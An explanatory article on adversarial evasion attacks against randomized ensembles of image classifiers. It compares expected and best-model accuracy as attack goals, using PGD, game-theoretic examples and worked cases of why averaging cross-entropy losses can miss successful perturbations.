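# Expected and worst-case accuracy loss when randomized ensembles of classifiers are attacked

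## Randomized ensembles and how they are attacked

A randomized ensemble is a machine-learning system that has a pool of trained classifiers and picks one at random to answer each input. The probability that the system picks a given classifier is that classifier's draw probability. Researchers proposed such systems as a defence against deliberately altered inputs, reasoning that an attacker who cannot tell which classifier will answer has a harder job than one who faces a single known model. How much harder depends on whether the attacker wants to lower the average accuracy of the pool or the accuracy of the classifier that best withstands the attack. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) calls such a system a "mixture" of classifiers, while *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) calls it a "randomized ensemble classifier",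 or REC.

### Classifiers, boundaries and margins

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and returns one label from a fixed list. One of the simplest is a linear classifier that takes two numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and returns "positive" if the total is above zero and "negative" otherwise.

A linear classifier might label each point by the sign of the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. The points where the score is zero form a straight line, the decision boundary, which separates the two labels. The point (2, 1) has a score of 5, so its label is positive. Its margin is its shortest distance to the boundary, which for a linear classifier is the absolute value of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. The weight vector here is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the margin is 1. An attacker can flip the label by moving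 the point slightly more than 1 unit straight toward the boundary.

A neural network computes a score for each possible label and returns the label with the highest score. Its decision boundary is a curved surface in a space with thousands of dimensions, which makes margins much harder to find. In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, Perdomo and Singer (2019) computed exact margins for linear classifiers of handwritten digits but could not do so for deep networks.

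### Perturbations and their budget

A perturbation is the change that an attacker adds to an input. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies this kind of attack as evasion, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a model already in use and does not interfere with its training. The exercise is pointless if the perturbation has no size limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey. Researchers therefore set a maximum size, called the budget, which they want small enough that a person would not notice the change.

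The size of an attack is commonly measured with one of two norms. The l2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. The same attack can have different sizes under the two norms. For example, an attack with an l2 budget of 0.75 cannot flip the label of the point (2, 1), whose margin is 1, but an attack with an l-infinity budget of 0.75 can, because it can lower both coordinates by 0.75 at once, which lowers the score by 5.25.

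For images, the usual l-infinity budget is 8/255 of the pixel range, or about 0.031. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each one up or down by at most 8 levels. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 such values. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack-resistant classifiers. The budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100, 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet, and 0.5 in a separate l2 track for CIFAR-10. To compare results across norms, Pinot and colleagues chose budgets whose allowed regions have equal volume, which pairs 0.03 in l-infinity with 0.8 in l2.

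This setup is an idealization. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that the system had marked uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without optimizing anything. The main advantage of a fixed budget is that it makes experiments comparable.

### Projected gradient descent

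The attacker wants to raise the 0-1 loss, which is 1 when the predicted label is wrong and 0 when it is right. This loss has no useful gradient, because it stays constant until the input crosses a decision boundary and then jumps. The attacker therefore uses a surrogate loss, a smooth function that grows as the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label falls. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability.

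Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction of change that raises the loss, and how steeply.
2. Take a step of fixed size in that direction. Under an l-infinity budget the attack uses only the signs, so every value moves by the same amount, up or down.
3. Project back into the budget. If the perturbation has grown too large, replace it with the nearest one allowed. For l-infinity this means trimming every change that exceeds the limit.

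In symbols, with y the correct label, α the step size and Π the projection, one round is

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ].

The attack increases the loss, but its name includes "descent" because increasing a function is the same as decreasing its negative. In the linear example, with an l-infinity budget of 0.75 and a step size of 0.2, each step lowers both coordinates. After three steps, the score has fallen from 5 to 0.8. The fourth step would bring the total change to 0.8 per coordinate, so the projection reduces it to 0.75. The score is then −0.25, which is on the wrong side of the boundary.

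In practice, the attack often starts from a random point within the budget, and it keeps pixel values in their valid range. Pinot and colleagues ran 100 iterations with steps of 2/255 under a budget of 8/255, and the testing framework *Auto-ART* (2026) uses the same three values by default. Measured accuracy can fall as the number of iterations increases. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack scored 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% against a single large gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper bound that a better search can lower.

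Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think that PGD lowers accuracy nearly as far as any attack can. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from single networks, though, so it may not apply to a pool of classifiers.

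### Adversarial training and transfer

Developers use the same search for defence in adversarial training. They perturb each batch of training inputs to fool the current classifier, then update it to label those inputs correctly. Mądry and colleagues describe this as an inner search for the perturbation with the highest loss and an outer search for the model parameters that minimize that loss. NIST counts adversarial training among the few defences that have held up, but notes that it requires extra computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks, at the 8/255 budget. Its accuracy on clean images is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

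Transfer occurs when a perturbation made for one model also fools another, and its strength varies. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) cites a 2020 experiment in which altered texts fooled the text classifier they targeted every time and fooled two classifiers of other designs 84.9% and 90.2% of the time. Transfer was weaker when Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with seven-step perturbations made on an independently trained copy. Accuracy fell to 64.2%, compared with 50.0% under direct attack. Perturbations made on a copy without adversarial training had little effect, leaving accuracy at 86.0%.

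Perdomo and Singer tested five linear digit classifiers, each of which could use only a random quarter of the pixels. They made perturbations against each classifier separately and kept the most successful. Average accuracy across the five was still 80%, which is what it would be if each perturbation fooled only the classifier it was made against.

### Drawing one classifier or averaging them all

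The main reason to randomize is that a perturbation that fools one classifier often doesn't fool another. Suppose that, for some input, each of two classifiers has a perturbation that fools it, but no allowed perturbation fools both. An attacker can then make either classifier on its own fail on that input every time. A system that chooses between them with a fair coin flip fails only half the time, whichever of the two perturbations the attacker picks.

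Pinot and colleagues work through a slightly more complex example. An ordinary classifier has eight points close enough to its boundary for an attacker to flip. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which blocks five of those attacks but opens four new ones, leaving seven. Mixing the original classifier half and half with a second one that answers differently near the boundary leaves two of the old attacks fully effective, cuts the other six to a success rate of one half, and adds three new ones that also work half the time, for an average of 6.5 successes. They also prove that for any deterministic classifier, some randomized classifier does better under attack, provided the attacker is penalized for altering inputs. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) argues for randomization without assuming such a penalty.

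Randomized ensembles are also attractive because they need less computation than averaging ensembles, the older way to use several models. An averaging ensemble runs every classifier on the input, adds up their scores and returns the label with the highest total. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) reports that recent robust averaging ensembles need four to five times the computation of a single model. A randomized ensemble stores all its classifiers but runs only one per answer, so if they share an architecture, it needs no more computation than a single model, however many classifiers it contains.

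The two designs also fail differently. If two classifiers out of three predict "cat" and one predicts "dog", a majority vote returns "cat" every time, while a randomized ensemble with equal draw probabilities returns "dog" a third of the time. An attacker must fool a majority of the classifiers to defeat a vote. Fooling a minority can be enough to defeat averaged scores, if those classifiers are wrong by a wide enough margin to outweigh the rest. A random draw has no threshold, and each further classifier that the attacker fools raises the chance of an error by that classifier's draw probability.

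The random choice of classifier must not depend on the input. Dbouk and Shanbhag include this requirement in the definition in their 2022 paper because it prevents attackers from tampering with the choice. If a system instead picked its classifier by a fixed calculation on the pixels, it would be a single deterministic classifier with a complicated boundary. An attacker who knew the rule could work out which classifier would answer a given image, or look for a perturbation that sent the image to the weakest one.

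In practice, a defender's gain depends on how much perturbations transfer between classifiers in the pool. A random draw helps on the inputs where each of two classifiers can be fooled but no single perturbation fools both. Dbouk and Shanbhag observe in the 2023 paper that transfer makes it very difficult to obtain many such inputs.

### What the attacker knows

Most work on randomized ensembles assumes a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the models. NIST calls this a very strong assumption and justifies it as a way to test a system against the most capable opponent. Perdomo and Singer also justify it on practical grounds, because many developers use pre-trained classifiers that anyone can download.

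For a randomized ensemble, the attacker usually knows the draw probabilities as well. Pinot and colleagues assume this explicitly, so their attack can compute averages over the pool exactly instead of estimating them from repeated draws. Perdomo and Singer assume less, and their attacker prepares for any choice the defender might make. The attacker never knows in advance which classifier will be drawn. If it did, it could target that classifier, and the randomness would offer no protection.

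Some defences are designed against a much weaker attacker. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) answer each query with a random subset of classifiers, each trained on different features of the data. They assume a black-box attacker, who can submit inputs and see the resulting labels but not the models, and they measure robustness by the number of queries a successful evasion takes. There is no simple way to convert that number into accuracy against a white-box attacker, so a defence that does well on one measure may do poorly on the other.

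### Two accuracies and two worst cases

There are two natural ways to score a pool of classifiers on the perturbations an attack produces. Expected accuracy is the average accuracy of the classifiers, weighted by their draw probabilities, or equivalently the share of correct answers the system would give over many draws. Best-model accuracy is the accuracy of the classifier that is most accurate under the attack. If a perturbation fools four of five equally likely classifiers, expected accuracy on that input is 20% and best-model accuracy is 100%.

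The two can differ greatly on real networks. Perdomo and Singer tried single-model attacks on five ImageNet networks of different designs, using 100 images that all five had classified correctly. The most effective attack reduced average accuracy to 70.2%, but on 99 of the 100 images at least one network still gave the right label.

The literature uses "worst case" for both measures. Pinot and colleagues mean the worst perturbation. Dbouk and Shanbhag's adversarial risk is a worst case in the same sense, since it is the error rate when every input receives the most damaging perturbation allowed. For a randomized ensemble, that error rate is still an average over the draw. Perdomo and Singer mean the worst outcome for the attacker, in which the defender happens to use the classifier that best resists the attack. It is clearer to use separate names: the "worst perturbation" is the allowed change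 that does the most damage, and the attacker's worst case is the model that best survives the attack, whose score is best-model accuracy.

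## Choosing the goal: average accuracy or the best surviving model

Before looking for a perturbation, an attacker has to decide whether to lower the ensemble's average accuracy or the accuracy of its best surviving model, because the best perturbation for one may not lower the other at all. The right choice depends on how the defender picks the classifier and what the attacker knows about that pick.

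### The two goals as formulas

Take one input x and a pool of n classifiers, where classifier i has draw probability pᵢ. Let Aᵢ(v) be 1 if classifier i still gives the correct label after the attacker adds the perturbation v to x, and 0 if it does not. To lower expected accuracy, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that minimizes

p₁A₁(v) + p₂A₂(v) + … + pₙAₙ(v).

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) use this objective and count a perturbation as adversarial only if it makes the sum strictly smaller than on the unaltered input. In *Lattice Climber Attack*, Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre write the same objective as a loss. The attacker maximizes one minus the sum, which is the probability that the system returns a wrong label.

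To lower best-model accuracy, the attacker may need a randomized attack, which is a probability distribution q over several perturbations of the same input. Aᵢ(q) is then the probability that classifier i answers correctly, and it can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The attacker chooses q to minimize

max { A₁(q), A₂(q), …, Aₙ(q) }.

Perdomo and Singer express this as maximizing the smallest expected 0-1 loss in the pool. Their formula does not include the draw probabilities.

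Best-model accuracy is never below expected accuracy under the same attack. Expected accuracy is an average of the Aᵢ weighted by the draw probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest Aᵢ, which is the best-model accuracy. The two are equal only when every classifier with a nonzero draw probability has that same accuracy.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, point out that a weighted sum is linear in its weights, so it is largest when all the weight is on a single model. Best-model accuracy is therefore also the expected accuracy that a defender would get by setting the draw probabilities after studying the attack. Wang and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the weights toward equality. With no penalty, the attacker faces the most resistant model. As the penalty grows without limit, the objective becomes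 the plain average, and varying the penalty gives a continuous range of goals between the two.

### Three models and two perturbations

Suppose three models all classify an image correctly, and only two perturbations within the attacker's budget fool any of them. Perturbation a fools models 1 and 2, and perturbation b fools only model 3. The table gives each model's accuracy on this image, and the fifth column gives the accuracy of a model drawn uniformly at random.

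| Attack | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Expected accuracy | Best-model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| b alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| a or b, half the time each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An attacker who wants to minimize expected accuracy should always use *a*. This reduces expected accuracy to 1/3 but leaves model 3 with an accuracy of 1. Mixing *a* and *b* equally lowers the best model's accuracy from 1 to 1/2, but raises expected accuracy from 1/3 to 1/2.

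If the attacker uses a with probability t, models 1 and 2 are right with probability 1 − t and model 3 with probability t. Expected accuracy under the uniform draw is (2 − t)/3, which falls as t rises and is lowest at t = 1. Best-model accuracy is the larger of t and 1 − t, which is lowest at t = 1/2, so no attack on this image minimizes both.

### Where the two goals agree

The uniform draw is a poor choice for this defender because it puts two thirds of the probability on models 1 and 2, which fail on the same perturbation and so are duplicates for this image. Let s be the probability of drawing model 3. Expected accuracy is s against a and 1 − s against b, and the attacker will use whichever perturbation makes it lower. The defender does best with s = 1/2, which guarantees an expected accuracy of 1/2. The other half of the probability can be split between models 1 and 2 in any way.

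Every draw gives 1/2 against the equal mix of a and b, so using model 3 half the time is only one of many best replies to that mix. But it is the only value of s that the attacker cannot exploit by switching to a or b alone.

The minimax theorem explains why the lowest best-model accuracy the attacker can force and the highest expected accuracy the defender can guarantee are both 1/2. Call the expected accuracy that remains after the attacker's best response to given draw probabilities a floor, and the accuracy of the model that best survives a given randomized attack a ceiling. No floor can be higher than any ceiling, because when that draw meets that attack, the expected accuracy has to lie between them. The theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that in a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the highest floor equals the lowest ceiling. This common number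 is the value of the game, and a pair of strategies that reaches it is an equilibrium.

The theorem requires a finite game, but an attacker has infinitely many perturbations to choose from. For the 0-1 loss, however, all that matters about a perturbation is which models it fools. Dbouk and Shanbhag use this in their 2023 paper to sort the allowed perturbations into at most 2ⁿ groups, or eight for a pool of three, so any finite pool gives a finite table. The attacker can ignore most of these perturbations. For example, one that fools only model 1 achieves nothing that perturbation a does not. Whether an equilibrium exists over an infinite set of classifiers is a harder question.

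So the two goals agree in value once the defender has chosen the best draw probabilities, but they still don't call for the same attack. Against a defender who draws model 3 half the time, a alone, b alone and the equal mix all give an expected accuracy of 1/2, yet a alone leaves model 3 at 100% accuracy. An attacker who finds a best response to the equilibrium draw therefore reaches the value of the game but may not have an equilibrium attack.

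Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, solved such a game with real defences. Their table had a row for each attack procedure and a column for each defence, and each entry was the defence's accuracy under that attack, averaged over sample images. A linear program finds the probabilities of drawing each defence that give the highest worst-case accuracy, and its dual, a paired linear program, gives the attacker's mix. They reported the lowest accuracy under any single attack in the study, which is also the lowest under any mix of those attacks, because expected accuracy under a mix is an average of the accuracies under each. The resulting ensemble kept 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 45% for the most robust single defence, and 24.5% compared with 11% on Tiny ImageNet. These worst-case figures hold only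 for the attacks in the table, and a stronger attack might lower them.

### Why the attacker has to randomize

With a single perturbation, best-model accuracy on an image is 0 if the perturbation fools every model in the pool and 1 otherwise. When no allowed perturbation fools them all, an attacker who uses only one cannot lower best-model accuracy, however many models it fools.

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, illustrate this with one data point and two linear classifiers. Moving the point left fools one classifier, and moving it right fools the other. If the attacker moves it one way 20% of the time and the other way 80%, one classifier is right 80% of the time. If the attacker chooses each direction equally often, each classifier is right 50% of the time.

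Perdomo and Singer measured the benefit on the five linear digit classifiers described earlier, this time telling three digits apart. For linear classifiers they could compute exactly which single perturbation fools the most models. On 30 of the 100 test images, no single perturbation fooled all five, so best-model accuracy was 30%. Mixing several perturbations lowered it to 16.8%, so on those 30 images the best surviving model was right about 56% of the time instead of always. Average accuracy over the five models rose slightly, from 12% to 13.4%. The three-model table shows the same trade-off, but there average accuracy rises much more for each point that best-model accuracy falls.

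Linear programming theory implies that an optimal mix never needs more perturbations than there are models in the pool. Gross and colleagues prove a much looser bound by merging attacks that fool each classifier on the same number of images, but their bound is still enough to make an exhaustive search finite.

An attacker who wants to lower expected accuracy has no reason to randomize. The expected accuracy under a mix of perturbations is the average of the expected accuracies under each one, so at least one perturbation in the mix works as well alone. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* proves the same for infinite sets of classifiers, showing that against fixed draw probabilities, an attacker who may randomize is exactly as powerful as one who moves each input to a single chosen point.

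In the three-model example, randomization also removes the advantage of moving second. If neither side may randomize and the defender picks a model first, the attacker fools it and accuracy is 0. If the attacker picks a perturbation first, the defender picks a model that the perturbation doesn't fool and accuracy is 1. Pinot and colleagues stress that the two orders need not give the same result, and they study the order in which the defender goes first. When both sides can randomize, accuracy in the example is 1/2 in either order.

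### One image or a whole test set

The formula for the maximum describes one image, and it can be extended to many images in two ways, which can give very different results. Perdomo and Singer find the best surviving model separately for each image and then average over the images. Gross and colleagues first compute each model's average accuracy over the whole data set and then take the best model.

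In an example with three models and three images, the attacker can fool either one model or the other two on each image. The single model is model 1 on the first image, model 2 on the second and model 3 on the third. If the attacker always fools the other two, one model is still right on each image, so the image-by-image figure is 100%. But each model is right on only one of the three images, so its accuracy is 33%.

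The image-by-image figure is 50% even if the attacker plays the equilibrium mix on each image, but a randomized ensemble cannot achieve that here. The figure assumes the defender can use different draw probabilities for each image. In a randomized ensemble the draw must not depend on the input, so the defender needs one set of probabilities for all three images. On each image, the attacker can reduce expected accuracy to the draw probability of the odd one out or lower. The three draw probabilities add up to 1, so expected accuracy averaged over the three images is at most 1/3.

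The image-by-image figure is always at least as high as the figure over the whole data set, because it lets the best model change from image to image. The whole-data-set figure is the relevant one for a defender who has to choose one model or one set of draw probabilities. An attacker trying to lower that figure also may not need to randomize. In this example, the attacker held every model to 33% with one perturbation per image, because the differences between images had the same effect as randomizing.

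### Which goal fits which system

Expected accuracy is a suitable goal when the system draws a model at random for each query, using fixed probabilities that the attacker knows. One model may survive the attack, but the defender cannot choose it for a particular query, so its accuracy counts only in proportion to how often the system draws it.

The maximum is the safer target for an attacker who knows the pool but not the draw probabilities, which Gross and colleagues call a gray-box attacker. In the three-model example, an attacker who assumes a uniform draw and uses only a expects the system to be right a third of the time. If the defender actually uses model 3 for 90% of queries, the system is right 90% of the time. The equal mix gives 50% whatever the draw probabilities are. But an attacker who knows that model 3 handles less than half the queries should use only a, because it then beats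 the mix whatever the exact probabilities are.

The attacker may not know the pool. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and Berard, 2020) studies an attacker who knows what kind of classifier the target is but cannot access or query it. A generator of perturbations plays against a classifier that trains in response, and the paper proves that this game has an equilibrium at which the generator can attack any classifier of that kind. This is the maximum goal again, applied to a whole class of possible models instead of a finite pool.

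The accuracy of the best surviving model is also the right target when the defender can change the draw probabilities after seeing the attack. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* gives an example with points on a line, which an attacker may move by at most 1. Each of two classifiers has an error rate of 100% under attack, and choosing between them with a fair coin lowers it to 75%. If the attacker always moves the points at 0 to the right, the defender can lower the error rate to 50% by always using the classifier that withstands this. If the attacker moves each of those points left or right by coin flip, the error rate stays at 75% and the defender cannot lower it by changing the draw probabilities.

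This works only if the defender responds to the attacker's overall strategy rather than to each altered image. If the defender could pick, for each altered image, a model that classifies it correctly whenever one exists, the attacker would gain nothing by mixing. But that defender would already know how to classify the image, and would no longer be drawing a model independently of the input.

A defender who uses the equilibrium draw can safely publish the probabilities. In the three-model example, an attacker who knows them still cannot push expected accuracy below 1/2. A defender with a uniform draw is worse off if the attacker learns of it, since the attacker can then use a alone to bring accuracy down to 1/3. The defender does worst by revealing which model the system has drawn.

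*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) provides evidence on this last kind of disclosure, from nine attacks tested in a study of 181 image classifiers. The attacker could not see the target, so had to make perturbations on a stand-in model, either with or without a defence against such attacks. The attacks worked better when the stand-in matched the target in this respect. On undefended CIFAR-10 models, undefended stand-ins reduced accuracy by 49.2 percentage points more than the best defended stand-in did. On defended models, even the least effective defended stand-in reduced accuracy by 4.6 points more than the undefended ones did. Knowing only whether the target has a defence can therefore help the attacker. Fenaux and colleagues treat an attacker who can react to the defender's choice as the second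 mover in a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first. When neither side sees the other's choice, they treat the two as moving at once. Their game has only two options per side and does not involve a pool answering queries, but it supports keeping the outcome of a draw secret.

How often the system draws a model also matters, though less than it may seem. Suppose a company installs each of three models on 100 of its 300 cameras, and the models respond to a and b as in the table. Showing every camera perturbation a fools 200 of them, while the equal mix fools 150 on average. Perturbation a is therefore better for fooling as many cameras as possible, just as it would be if the system drew a new model for each query. It also gives the best odds in a single attempt on one camera chosen at random. The mix is better when the attacker must fool a particular camera and doesn't know how its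 owner chose the model, since the owner may have deliberately picked model 3, which a does not fool.

Drawing a model once per device or session, instead of once per query, changes how errors are distributed across users. With a fresh draw per query, all users see about the same error rate. With one draw per device, the same perturbation fools the same 200 cameras every time and never fools the other 100. The expected accuracy of 1/3 is correct for the fleet but not for any single camera, and best-model accuracy applies only to the cameras that drew the best model. An operator who is responsible for each device would also want to know the accuracy of the weakest model, which is 0 here and is not captured by either measure. A draw per session has the same effect until the session ends. Repeated attempts by the attacker also matter, because a perturbation that fails once on a fixed model will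 keep failing.

*What's in the box?!* (2021) proposes this kind of deployment, with models trained so that a perturbation for one does not carry over to the others. It tests a set of four models, giving the attacker access to between one and all four. Accuracy fell to nearly 0 on every model the attacker had used to make the perturbation and stayed high on the rest. When the attacker had all four, expected and best-model accuracy were both close to 0, so the choice of goal made no difference. The choice matters most when the attacker can fool some of the models at once but not all of them.

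### The dispute over the right goal

Researchers disagree about the correct goal for an attack on a randomized ensemble. Perdomo and Singer conclude that a proper attack on a learner who randomizes across models must target the maximum accuracy among those models. They argue that the attacker doesn't know which classifier the learner will use, and that an attack designed for a uniform draw may leave one classifier with perfect accuracy. With an attack on the maximum, it doesn't matter to the attacker which classifier the learner chooses.

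Part of their evidence concerns attacks on averaged scores, not attacks that minimize expected accuracy. One of the attacks they criticize targets an averaging ensemble, in the hope that a perturbation that fools the averaged scores will fool the individual models too. On the five ImageNet networks, it left a mean accuracy of 26.2% and a best-model accuracy of 55%. That is a good reason not to attack averaged scores, but an attacker can minimize expected accuracy without doing so. The fairer comparison is with their own single-perturbation attack on the uniform draw, which reduced mean accuracy to 16.2% and best-model accuracy to 36%. Mixing perturbations then lowered best-model accuracy to 24.2%.

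In the same experiment, mean accuracy also fell, from 16.2% to 15.12%. Against a uniformly drawn classifier, no mix of perturbations can lower average accuracy more than the best single perturbation, so the gradient search must have missed better single perturbations on some images. For neural networks, some of the apparent advantage of targeting the maximum may therefore come from searching longer.

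Pinot and colleagues, by contrast, judge a mixture by its average error under the best attack on it, as do Dbouk and Shanbhag in both papers. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues say this most explicitly, calling maximizing the expected 0-1 loss "the correct objective for attacking a finite mixture". All of them treat the draw probabilities as part of the system under attack, just like the networks' weights, so the system's accuracy is its expected accuracy.

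Both sides are right given what they assume about how the classifier is drawn. Perdomo and Singer's learner has a set of classifiers and may use them in any proportion, so expected accuracy is undefined until the proportions are set. The mean accuracies they report assume a uniform draw, which the learner need not use. The other researchers fix the proportions in advance and let the attacker see them, so the attacker doesn't have to prepare for any others.

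Using the wrong goal for a system can give a misleading estimate of its accuracy. In the three-model example with a published uniform draw, an attacker who follows Perdomo and Singer's advice succeeds half the time instead of two thirds. A test based on that attack would report 50% accuracy, although a simpler attack reduces it to 33%. The opposite mistake is to test a pool with a alone, report 33%, and conclude that the attack would do as well against an operator who can change the draw. That operator could switch to model 3 and be right every time.

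## Attacking the average: why raising the average loss can fail

The natural first attack for lowering expected accuracy is projected gradient descent on the pool's average loss, with each classifier's loss weighted by its probability of being drawn. Pinot and colleagues tested their ensembles with an attack of this kind. Such an attack can fail even when some perturbation would halve the system's accuracy.

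### From random images to random classifiers

The attack comes from work on a different problem, which was to make perturbations that still work in a photograph. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, observed that ordinary perturbations tend to stop working when the viewpoint, lighting or camera noise changes. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), takes a probability distribution over such changes and looks for the altered image x′ that maximizes the average of

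log P(target label | t(x′))

over random changes t, minus a penalty for visible differences. The attacker draws new random changes at every gradient step and averages the resulting gradients. The authors tested 1,000 altered ImageNet images under random rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness and noise, and on average the classifier returned the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern that made the classifier call it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

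*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) applied the method to defences that add randomness, for example by transforming each image at random before classifying it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe it as a general way to attack any randomized model by sampling its randomness several times and averaging the gradients. In a randomized ensemble, the random element is the choice of classifier. The attacker knows the probability of drawing each classifier, so it does not need to sample. At each step, it averages the gradients of all the classifiers, weighted by those probabilities.

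### The average of the losses and the loss of the average

The expected-loss attack has two versions. Let L be the surrogate loss, y the correct label, and fᵢ(x + v) the scores that classifier i gives after the attacker adds perturbation v. The first version maximizes the average of the losses,

p₁L(f₁(x + v), y) + … + pₙL(fₙ(x + v), y),

and the second maximizes the loss of the averaged output,

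L(p₁f₁(x + v) + … + pₙfₙ(x + v), y).

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call them EOL-PGD and LOE-PGD, for "expectation of the loss" and "loss of the expectation".

If L is the 0-1 loss, the first formula is the randomized ensemble's error rate, so maximizing it is the correct goal. The second formula is the error of an ensemble that averages its classifiers' scores. Suppose there are two labels and a positive score means the correct one. One classifier is drawn with probability 0.9 and gives a score of +1, and the other is drawn with probability 0.1 and gives −20. The weighted average is −1.1, so the averaging ensemble answers incorrectly, but the randomized ensemble still answers correctly 90% of the time.

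Perdomo and Singer compared attacking the averaged output of their linear digit classifiers with using the best single perturbation. With three digits, the strongest attack on the average left a mean accuracy of 31.4%, while the best single perturbation left 12%. With two digits, the figures were 33.8% and 12.8%. A poor search cannot explain the gap, because they could compute the strongest attack on the average exactly for linear classifiers.

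Besides the problem of outsized scores, they point out that a classifier already giving the wrong answer still contributes to the gradient. This can steer the search away from perturbations that would fool more of the classifiers.

Researchers still use both methods, averaging the scores or averaging the losses. Pinot and colleagues averaged the scores in their PGD attack, but found that averaging the losses worked better on some images, because classifiers in a pool can produce very different scores for the same image. For their other attack, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation, they tried both methods and kept the perturbation with the higher expected error. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), which studies transfer to unknown models, describes averaging the losses as the early approach and averages the scores instead.

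### An example with two linear classifiers

Maximizing the classifiers' average loss is guaranteed to find the perturbation that most reduces expected accuracy only when the loss is the 0-1 loss. With cross-entropy, the perturbation that maximizes the average can fail to fool any of the classifiers.

Take two linear classifiers, each with draw probability one half. Their weight vectors are w₁ = (0.866, 0.5) and w₂ = (−0.866, 0.5), both of length 1, and both have a bias of 0.8. The input is the origin, its correct label is positive, and the attacker has an l2 budget of 1. After a perturbation v = (v₁, v₂), the scores are

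f₁ = 0.866v₁ + 0.5v₂ + 0.8
f₂ = −0.866v₁ + 0.5v₂ + 0.8.

Both classifiers start with a score of 0.8 and a margin of 0.8, so the attacker can fool either one within the budget. For a positive label and a score s, cross-entropy is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ).

| Perturbation | Score 1 | Score 2 | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Average loss | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.371 | 100% |
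| (0, −1) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.554 | 0.554 | 100% |
| −w₁ = (−0.866, −0.5) | −0.2 | 1.3 | 0.798 | 0.241 | 0.520 | 50% |

The perturbation (0, −1) gives the highest average cross-entropy loss of any within the budget, but both classifiers still classify the input correctly. The perturbation −w₁ gives a lower average loss but causes the first classifier to misclassify it, so the system is wrong half the time. A test that used the expected-loss attack would therefore measure 100% accuracy under attack when the true figure is 50%.

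The attacker cannot do better than 50%, because no single perturbation fools both classifiers. The two scores add up to v₂ + 1.6. Since v₂ cannot go below −1, the sum is at least 0.6, so at least one score is positive.

Maximizing the average cross-entropy fails here because a classifier's loss can rise without its answer changing. Moving straight down to (0, −1) does this to both classifiers, lowering their scores from 0.8 to 0.3. Switching from there to −w₁ changes the first classifier's answer and adds 0.244 to its loss, but takes 0.313 off the second's, so the average loss falls. Attacking the average score fails in the same way, because that score, 0.5v₂ + 0.8, is also lowest at (0, −1).

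A more thorough search would not help. Among perturbations of length 1, the average loss has a single peak, at (0, −1), and gradient ascent with small steps reaches it from any starting point. If it starts at −w₁, it moves away from a perturbation that works. About a tenth of the perturbations within the budget fool one of the classifiers, so a random start sometimes fools one before the first step, and the attack then undoes that success.

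Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function inconsistent when optimizing it perfectly can still fail to produce a successful attack. They found this problem in several published evaluations and distinguish it from the more familiar problem of losses that are hard to optimize.

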